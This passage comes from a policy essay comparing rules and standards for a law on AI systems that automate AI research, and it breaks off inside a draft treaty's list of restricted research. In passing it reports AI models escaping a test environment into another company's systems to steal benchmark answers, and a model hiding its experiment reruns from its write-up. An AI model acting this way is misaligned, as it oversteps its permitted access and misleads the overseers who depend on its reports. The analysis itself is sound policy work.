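# Bright-line rules or adjudicated standards for a ban on automated AI research

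## What is the choice between a rule and a standard, and why does it arise for AI research?

A legislature that wants people to drive safely can forbid anyone to drive faster than 55 miles an hour, or it can require everyone to drive at a reasonable speed. Lawyers call the 55-mile limit a rule, or a bright-line rule, because the legislature fixes its content in advance. A court then only has to determine how fast the car was going. Lawyers call the duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. Its terms are general, so nobody knows exactly what it requires on a particular road on a wet evening until somebody judges the case.

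The adjudicator who decides these cases may be a court, an agency, a trade panel or a treaty body. A speed limit leaves the adjudicator little to do beyond checking that the speed was measured correctly, whereas under a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, the adjudicator makes much of the law case by case, after the driver has acted.

The 55-mile limit is over-inclusive because it prohibits conduct the legislature had no wish to prevent, such as driving at 60 on an empty, straight road. It is also under-inclusive, because it allows a driver to pass a school at 54 in thick fog. A standard can avoid both errors, since an adjudicator can acquit the first driver and convict the second. But adjudicators make mistakes and disagree with one another, and a nervous driver who cannot predict the verdict may drive at 35.

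Most laws fall between a pure rule and a pure standard, so a drafter chooses how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to the adjudicator. A speed limit with an exception for urgent journeys contains a standard, since someone must decide what was urgent. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed becomes more like a rule once courts have held often enough that 80 in a town is never reasonable. A legislature can also presume that any speed above 55 is unreasonable unless the driver proves otherwise.

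Lawmakers, AI companies and campaigners now face this choice over proposals to ban, delay or license the use of AI to build better AI. A law could set how many days must pass before anyone uses a new model to improve the next one. Or it could forbid research that poses an "unreasonable risk" and let an agency decide case by case what qualifies.

### What the proposals aim at, and why

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop more capable AI systems, with people doing little or none of the work. *When AI builds itself*, which the AI developer Anthropic published in June 2026, divides that work into engineering (writing code, setting up the computing infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). If AI systems did all of it, each could build a more capable successor, which could then build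 another, in a cycle called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, even within one company. In June, Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and added, "We are not there yet." In September, the company's chief executive used it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he wrote was starting to happen across the industry. A ban on recursive self-improvement would have covered the leading labs under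 the September meaning but nobody under the June one.

One reason for wanting restrictions is that faster progress leaves less time to test each model. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, marked a large jump in cybersecurity skill. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, cannot rule out that automated research would bring jumps of that size every week, or even every day. Defenders would then have little time to prepare, and in some fields they might never catch up. Fist and Khan doubt, for example, that anyone can "patch" the world against an engineered virus the way programmers patch software.

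Another worry is that people will stop understanding what they are building. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, because Claude produces code faster than staff can read it. One employee described having "no idea what I've been up to anymore" on days when everything breaks. The danger grows if the models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their developers intended, because a flaw in one model could carry over into the successors it builds. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes an example of misaligned behavior from July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a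 more capable group of AI agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. This is a guess from a competitor of OpenAI, though Amodei concedes that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too.

Competition is a reason to address these worries through law. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so even a company that would like to go slower has reason not to. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support.

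There is also a serious case against slowing AI research, because it would delay whatever good the research would do. Those who want to slow it expect a great deal of good. Amodei, for example, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Fist and Khan call slowing the technology down "a drastic step", but they also think much of the loss is avoidable, because researchers and computing power withdrawn from automated research could go into applying existing models and strengthening defences. Companies are unlikely to move them there without some incentive.

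Another objection to a ban is that some rivals would not comply. Anthropic accepts that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up, and notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. This objection matters for how a ban is worded as well as whether to have one, because even a precise limit restrains only willing developers if nobody can detect violations.

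Sceptics also doubt that a runaway cycle will occur. Salvaggio points out that much of the recent gain in AI ability comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, especially in mathematics and coding, and that this may not carry over to tasks such as choosing a good research question. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished human papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Anthropic replies that great new ideas arrive years apart, that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this work well.

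Any such cycle is also subject to what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI did nine tenths of the work of research instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. The last tenth might be human judgement, or it might equally be computing power, since experiments need chips however clever the experimenter is.

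### How far automation has gone

Anthropic reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

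Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic's evidence on the rest is more mixed. The company gives each new model the same exercise, making a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Because that exercise fixes the goal in advance, Anthropic tested judgement separately by finding moments in real research sessions when the human had taken a wrong turn and having models propose the next step. A second model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's in 64% of 129 cases. On another 127 occasions, when the human had chosen well, models came out ahead only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore shows that Claude can often improve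 on a researcher's mistakes, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researcher.

All of this is a company's account of itself. METR, a group that evaluates AI models and their risks, provides an outside view in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

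METR also guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This 80% is a share of the increase in pace and is unrelated to the 80% of merged code. On the simplest reading, if progress went from a speed of 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without AI's help.

The central estimate of 1.9 is uncertain and rests on an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the data, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders cannot easily narrow this range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Accounts of METR's relationship with Anthropic also conflict. Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, while Bot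 Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

This spread would make even a numerical legal limit hard to apply. If a legislature forbade any developer to progress at more than one and a half times its earlier pace, METR's range for Anthropic would include values above and below the limit. Somebody would have to choose the benchmarks, the baseline period and the models to count, and those choices would decide the case. Anthropic's voluntary thresholds already raise the same difficulty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating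 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), saying that Anthropic appeared to have already passed the point of "dramatic acceleration".

A test of AI working alone gave a much less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced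 a better score, and Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. Two newer models still did not fully match the human method, although it was probably in their training data.

One published method is a narrow test, and both of the models that worked without knowledge of it now have successors. Still, Epoch's result is compatible with METR's, because METR measured a company whose researchers use AI all day, whereas Epoch tested AI without the researchers. In late 2026, AI was greatly speeding up AI research but could not carry it out from start to finish, and no one knows how long that will last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). For now, a law that applied only to complete automation would restrict very little, while one that covered whatever is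 producing the current acceleration would affect the daily work of thousands of engineers.

### Three tests for a law

Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A drafter can write the conditions for triggering and lifting a pause as rules or as standards, and the more they resemble standards, the more depends on the adjudicator. With three questions, we can compare the options and learn from fields with a longer record than AI.

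The precision of a law can affect whether people comply with it. Drivers can obey a speed limit only if they know what it is, and they are more likely to obey it if they expect the police to notice speeding. A precise rule makes it easier to know what the law requires, but it makes violations easier to detect only if the police can measure what the rule limits.

Threshold gaming is changing what one does just enough to fall outside a rule while keeping most of what the rule was meant to prevent. A driver who brakes for a speed camera and then speeds up again has complied at the only point where anyone measures, but the road is no safer. People can game a rule a great deal even when the measured rate of compliance is high, so whether they comply and whether they game the rule are separate questions.

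The choice also affects whether the losing party and the public accept the decisions. A driver fined for doing 60 may resent the fine but seldom disputes what the limit was, whereas one convicted of driving at an unreasonable speed may suspect that another judge would have acquitted, and will want to hear reasons. An AI developer ordered to stop a research programme under a standard would also want reasons, as would its competitors and the public. But if METR's experience at Anthropic is any guide, much of the evidence behind the order would be secret.

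## Why is it hard to say where automated AI research begins?

A law against automated AI research has to specify which of an AI company's activities it covers. This is hard because AI now plays a part in every stage of making a model, not just in one kind of job.

### The steps of making a model

Work on a new model starts with ideas about what might improve it, such as a different network design or a new way of training. People still choose most of the problems, but AI can sometimes do the rest of the work. In one project Anthropic describes, people set the question and the scoring rules, and Claude agents (AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves) designed every experiment.

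Engineers then turn the ideas into code, and at Anthropic, Claude now writes most of that code. Claude also automatically reviews every proposed change before it goes in. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that this review would have caught about a third of them.

Models also need training data, and Owen and Bye list creating datasets among the jobs AI can already do. One model writes practice problems or worked solutions, and another trains on them.

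Training needs constant attention because jobs fail. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

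In the later stages of training, a model produces many answers, and something must grade them so that training can favour the good ones. Salvaggio explains that a program can do this for mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong. For other answers, developers often use a second model. AI systems therefore routinely shape other AI systems, and nobody reads most of the grades.

Developers also use AI to help evaluate the finished model. For example, Anthropic measures how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks by having a Claude model read and judge the record of each session.

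Engineers also try to make software run faster on the chips they have, which gives them more training for the same money. Anthropic's exercise in speeding up a small training program is a miniature version of this work. AI has also contributed to chip design. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its agent AlphaEvolve had simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI processors.

### Six cases

Hardly anyone wants to ban a tool that finishes an engineer's line of code. Most supporters of a ban would want it to cover AI systems that invent training methods and choose among them on their own. The cases below use invented figures and go roughly from easiest to hardest.

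1. A model suggests the next few lines as an engineer types, and the engineer accepts or deletes each suggestion. The model ends up writing 80% of the code.
2. A short program, written by an engineer, tries 300 combinations of training settings over a 60-hour weekend and keeps the best. It uses 3,000 processor-hours, one processor-hour being one graphics processor running for an hour. Engineers ran searches like this long before chatbots existed, so it is unclear whether the program counts as AI.
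3. A model writes a million practice problems for another model, grades them and throws out the bad ones. This takes 30 hours and 500 processor-hours. An engineer then starts the training run.
4. An agent spends eight hours and 50 processor-hours rewriting the software on which training runs. An engineer approves the new version, and every later training run costs half as much.
5. Agents spend a week on a safety question, writing the code and starting their own experiments, which use 5,000 processor-hours. The method they find makes models easier to supervise and also more capable.
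6. Agents propose twenty new training methods and a person approves the batch. The agents write the code, test all twenty, keep the best and propose twenty more. Each round takes 20 hours, and the agents use 4,000 processor-hours a week.

Suppose a legislature considers four limits. AI may not write more than half the code for a project, start a training run that no person has approved, work for more than 24 hours without a person checking, or use more than 1,000 processor-hours a week. The table shows whether each limit would forbid each case, assuming the search program counts as AI.

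| Case | Half the code | Human approval | 24 hours | 1,000 processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Yes | No | No | No |
| Search over settings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing and grading data | No | No | Yes | No |
| Speeding up training software | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safety experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Methods approved in batches | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The code-completion tool and the agent that rewrites the training software have the same answer in every column, although the tool saves an engineer some typing and the agent halves the cost of training. The old-fashioned search breaks more of the limits than the agents that invent training methods do, and only the safety project breaks all four.

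Changing the rule's numbers would change what it permits. For example, raising the time limit to 72 hours would permit the weekend search and the data-writing model, but it would not separate code completion from the agent that halves the cost of training.

A fifth possible limit, on how much AI speeds up research, does not fit in the table because it applies to a whole company. If one company did all six things and its research sped up too much, the limit would forbid all six, including the code completion.

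### What each limit gets wrong

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to who directs the work. If an engineer decides what a function should do, lets a model write eight of its ten lines and reads all ten before using them, AI has written 80% of the code under full human direction. Conversely, if people wrote 100,000 lines of a company's software by hand and an agent added 500, AI would have written only about 0.5% of the code, but those 500 lines could choose which training methods to keep. Anthropic's own figures differ widely depending on what it counts. Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, but in September the company said Claude "leads" about a quarter of its research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

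Human approval seems closer to what people care about. In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. But Clymer, Duan and colleagues note in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear".

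Approval can easily become a formality. If the person who approves training methods in batches of twenty has an hour for each batch, each method gets three minutes. That is probably enough time to read the agents' summary but not to check it. Such summaries can mislead, as GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did in Epoch AI's test. The approver may also have no practical reason to refuse, since the agents' earlier suggestions worked and competitors are moving quickly. Yet the same approval requirement would make an engineer approve all 300 runs of the weekend search separately, even though the engineer had already chosen which settings to try.

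A law could require more than a signature. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers fully understand how their systems are trained and tested, and that they avoid relying on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. Requiring that understanding would be better than accepting a three-minute glance, but it would turn the approval rule into a standard, because an adjudicator would have to decide whether the approver had understood enough.

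Whether a company complies with a limit on unsupervised hours depends on how it divides the work. The agents in Anthropic's safety project worked for 800 hours in total. Ten agents sharing those hours equally would each work for 80 and break a 24-hour limit, but a hundred agents could do the same research in eight hours each and comply. A legislature could limit total hours instead, but models get more done per hour as they improve, so a fixed total will permit more research with each new model. The agent that fixed Anthropic's crashing training jobs did days of human work in two hours. A 24-hour limit would also force somebody to interrupt a model filtering practice problems over a long weekend, a job few people would think of supervising.

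Computing power is easier to count, but research that uses little of it can matter a great deal. The agent that rewrote the training software used 50 processor-hours. If the company's next training run would have needed ten million processor-hours, the rewrite saves five million. A limit of 1,000 processor-hours would allow that work, but would stop agents from using 2,000 to test an existing model for faults.

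Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, gives a related reason not to rely only on limits on computing power. Scher points out that progress comes from better algorithms as well as more chips: "If you only banned one of these, the other would continue." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, wants a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, and its draft therefore restricts research too, although Scher concedes that verifying such a ban "looks pretty hard". Some of the proposed technical controls would also do little about agents. Slowing the connections between groups of chips would hinder a large training run, in which the groups constantly exchange updates. But running a trained model needs very little communication between groups, so agents could carry on much as before.

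### Measuring the speed-up

A limit on how fast research speeds up would avoid these problems by targeting the effect that worries people. Anthropic has a voluntary threshold of this kind, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out its terms. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings what would have taken two at the baseline pace. The baseline takes account of the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

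People with access to the evidence have struggled to apply this threshold, even though the number two makes it look like a rule. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

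Later data did not settle the question, because METR's October estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as Bot Mutiny reports. On November 9 Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A judge enforcing the threshold as law would still need to know which of the two counted.

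A threshold that includes expected acceleration is harder to check because it depends on company forecasts, and Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts out of the public record. But a limit that applied only to observed acceleration could come into force too late. Benchmark scores show faster research only after that research has produced a better model, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterwards.

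A limit on speed-up is also unfair between companies. Suppose a leading company goes from gaining 10 points a year on some index of ability to gaining 19, while a small rival goes from 2 to 5. A ban on doubling the rate of improvement would stop the rival and permit the leader, even though the leader is improving almost four times as fast. A new company that had used AI heavily from its first day would have no earlier rate for comparison.

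Asking employees how much AI helps them would be quicker than waiting for benchmark results, but in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions, and its own earlier research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It can also be unclear what an answer means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fourfold gain could mean that Anthropic would do just as well if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in each hour, and describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. A typical employee may well produce four times as much of some things without the whole company's research going four times as fast.

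### Exempting safety research

All four limits in the table prohibit the safety project, but a legislature might reasonably want to exempt it. Clymer and colleagues worry about "adaptation lag", in which safety measures fall behind quickly changing capabilities. If AI can help safety researchers catch up, banning them from using it could make the lag worse.

Anthropic's safety project shows how hard it would be to write the exemption. The agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Anthropic measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using roughly $18,000 of computing,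 though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

That score measures how much of a strong model's ability training can bring out when the guidance is poor. A developer with no interest in safety would want this too, because it would help train models on problems where correct answers are scarce. If the law exempted research by its purpose, companies could describe much ordinary research as safety work. If it exempted research by its effects, nobody would know whether an experiment was legal until it had finished.

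A narrower exemption could let agents test finished models for faults but forbid them to train new ones. It would be much easier to apply, but it would not cover Anthropic's experiment, which depended on training the stronger model.

There is also little evidence on how much an exemption would help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and proposes ways to find out.

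### How researchers have tried to draw the line

Several researchers have defined automation by imagining what would happen if a company lost its AI or its people. Clymer and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 20 specialists, say that AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering when giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. A company that would lose 40% of its output without agents and 30% without half its staff meets this definition. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, uses a more demanding test for full automation. The leading company must be able to fire all its technical staff and still have its progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%.

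These definitions capture what matters better than a count of lines or hours. But no company will fire half its researchers to find out whether it is breaking the law, so an adjudicator would have to rely on estimates. Cotra calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary" and warns that changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple a forecast of when it will arrive. The date on which a ban took effect could also depend heavily on the definition.

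Clymer and colleagues define a second threshold, for the danger of very rapid improvement. AI crosses it if, within about a year, it could improve enough to be able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. It would have to improve this much with only a handful of people helping, and with less than a hundred times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Parts of this definition are precise, but applying it would require forecasting whether AI could become capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not intend either threshold as law, and describe them as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

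The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, which is developing risk thresholds with AI companies and government bodies, also defines recursive self-improvement as a cycle. A single improvement, such as faster training software, does not seem to meet this definition by itself, but a company that uses each new model to help develop the next already has a cycle, and even its code-completion tool contributes to it. The institute expects recursive self-improvement to arrive gradually and reports no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. That may be easier to answer than whether a company's research is recursive, since a regulator can inspect how the company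 has connected its agents to its training systems.

In a 2025 essay, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer criticises some campaigners' proposal to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that a law defined by its final outcome takes effect too late, and that legislators should ban specific precursors instead. Nuclear agreements, for example, use quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. If nobody supplies a good definition, the lawyer expects policymakers to limit computing power, because it is easy to measure, and companies to find ways round the limit.

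I find the objection to outcomes convincing, and it also applies to observed research speed-up. The nuclear comparison is less helpful. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and physics establishes its connection with bombs. The lawyer's suggested equivalents for AI, which the essay offers only as illustrations, include systematic deception and a model's ability to copy itself without help. A model could invent excellent training methods without either.

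### What better measurement could settle

Some of the uncertainty exists only because outsiders lack information. They cannot tell how much computing power a company's agents use, which training runs those agents start or how long anyone spends reading their proposals. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, public information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than labour. A law could require companies to record this kind of information and let inspectors see it. According to Zinner, Anthropic already plans to record critical development activity to detect security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems.

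Records of that kind would settle many disputes about the six cases, such as whether the company had split a long job among a hundred agents or whether an engineer had really read the code. Better benchmarks could also narrow METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other questions would remain even if the company recorded everything. Suppose an inspector knows that a person spent three minutes on each of twenty training methods, read only the agents' summary and approved all of them. The inspector still has to decide whether that was meaningful approval. Likewise, a full account of the weekend search would not determine whether the program was AI, and knowing every result of the safety project would not determine whether to call it safety research. A legislature with a perfect measurement of Cotra's slowdown would still have to choose between 25% and 40%.

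A legislature can answer such questions by decree. It could require thirty minutes of human review for each training method, just as it can set a speed limit of 55 when 50 or 60 would also be defensible. Evidence about how often reviewers miss serious faults would help it choose the number. But the number of faults they miss changes gradually with review time, so the legislature would still have to decide how many to accept.

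## Which current proposals are rules, and which are standards?

Several lawmakers and organisations have proposed such laws, with requirements ranging from a set number of days to a duty to take reasonable steps. Most combine a precise number or a list with a phrase that someone would have to interpret. American lawmakers have announced several of their proposals through summaries, so the bills may be more precise than their sponsors' wording so far.

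### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines federal legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

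Amodei proposes the wait as a way to draw a line on a broad spectrum of automation in AI research. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to make their chips do arithmetic more efficiently and to write code for filtering data, which Amodei considers unremarkable. Full recursive self-improvement, with nobody intervening in or understanding the process, is at the other end, and Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

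With a waiting period, the regulator doesn't have to decide where on this spectrum automation becomes excessive, because the rule restricts only the new model, and only for a time. A company could still automate its research as heavily as it liked with the previous model. But the wording also covers routine uses. If a new model writes a better data filter in its first week, it has arguably enhanced a future model. Either the engineer who asked for the filter has broken the law, or somebody must decide that data filters don't count.

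Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. After training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will wait 14 days before using the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty, and Anthropic decides what the terms mean.

### The wording of the 14-day promise

The 14-day period is as exact as a speed limit. Anyone with access to Anthropic's logs could check whether it had passed, provided everyone agreed on when it began.

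They might not agree, because training has no single end. Suppose a company finishes the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, on March 1, and finishes the later stages on April 10. If the wait starts on March 1, it ends on March 15, before there is a finished model to restrict. If it starts on April 10, it ends on April 24, but on a literal reading researchers could use the partly trained model throughout late March. Developers also keep training models after releasing them, so someone must decide which updates start a new wait. If a company would spend the first two weeks testing a model anyway, the wait may change little.

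It is also unclear which frontier a model has to advance. It could be the best model Anthropic has built or the best anyone has built, and the comparison might or might not include models that companies haven't released. A model might also be better than its predecessor at mathematics but worse at coding. If Anthropic counted a gain of five points on some index as an advance, five successive models that each gained four points would add twenty points without triggering a wait. A model that matches the current best at a tenth of the price doesn't advance capabilities, but the company could run ten times as many research agents on it for the same money.

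The phrase "research aimed at improving the capabilities" raises the problems of the six cases again. The agent that halves the cost of training is meant to save money, but the company may well spend the savings on a bigger model. The safety project is meant to improve supervision, but its method also makes models more capable. When an engineer uses code completion to write an experiment, a person is doing the research, and it is debatable whether the company has applied the model to it.

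Amodei's version for legislation drops the word "aimed" and would forbid using the model to enhance future ones. Compliance would then depend on the effects of the work rather than its purpose, and the company may not know those effects until it has trained the next model.

Anthropic could have made the blunter promise to keep each new model off every computer its research staff use until 14 days after the last step of training. An auditor could check this from access records. But the staff could not use the model during those two weeks for safety research, which nobody wants to delay.

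### Is 14 days too short?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, doesn't object to the wording but finds 14 days absurdly short. Suppose that once AI can fully build its successors, Anthropic loses the ability to stop what it has made after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would delay this by 84 days. Häggström calls this estimate optimistic, partly because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

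The gain is smaller after allowing for the research the company can do with its older model during each wait. If each new model made research go twice as fast as the one before, the older model would do in a 14-day wait what the new one could do in seven days. Each wait would therefore delay the company's research by only seven days, and six would delay it by 42. On the same assumption, six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 180 to 270 days.

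*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Amodei's answer that the period may grow and that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei considers this delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

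Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that a full stop would be infeasible and might let authoritarian states get there first. They disagree about how dangerous the work is. Raising 14 to 90 would partly meet Häggström's objection but would leave every unclear phrase in the promise.

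### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks Amodei's plan goes too far. Axios reported in December that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. In a September CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks had said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

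EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) sets out Sacks's economic argument against a proposal to apply safety rules to models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The leading models used about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the rules could cover developers far behind the frontier. Large companies can more easily afford to comply than these smaller rivals.

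That is a good reason to examine the number closely, but it is a weak objection to the waiting period, which would not affect a firm that never trains a frontier model. The costs Sacks describes would come mainly from assessments and testing, and Congress could spare most small developers those costs by raising the cutoff. A leading company might still gain a less visible advantage by helping an agency decide what "significantly greater capabilities" means.

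Amodei answered critics of Anthropic's record on regulation in a post on X in December. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the post in translation. Amodei says he read economic theory on regulatory capture while working on a California bill in 2024, and concluded that capture does happen in some industries but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes almost no sense.

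The rest of the plan is better evidence than this assurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. A company that waited the full 90 days could therefore still lose a lawsuit for failing to take reasonable care. A firm seeking shelter from regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. However, an earlier Anthropic draft of federal legislation would have overridden state laws much more broadly. After it leaked, Amodei called that breadth a mistake and admitted he had not read the draft.

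### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty contains a very precise limit and a very open one. The precise limit would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². A developer can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The ban would begin at a thousandth of the figure EconoTimes gives for the leading models. An inspector might still have to decide whether two runs of 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations that together produce one model count as a single run.

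A limit on operations doesn't depend on whether people or AI systems designed the training run. Nor do the treaty's restrictions on research, in *Article VIII*, which apply to human researchers as well as machines. The article lists five kinds of restricted research:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use;
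- methods for training across scattered computers, or on widely available hardware;
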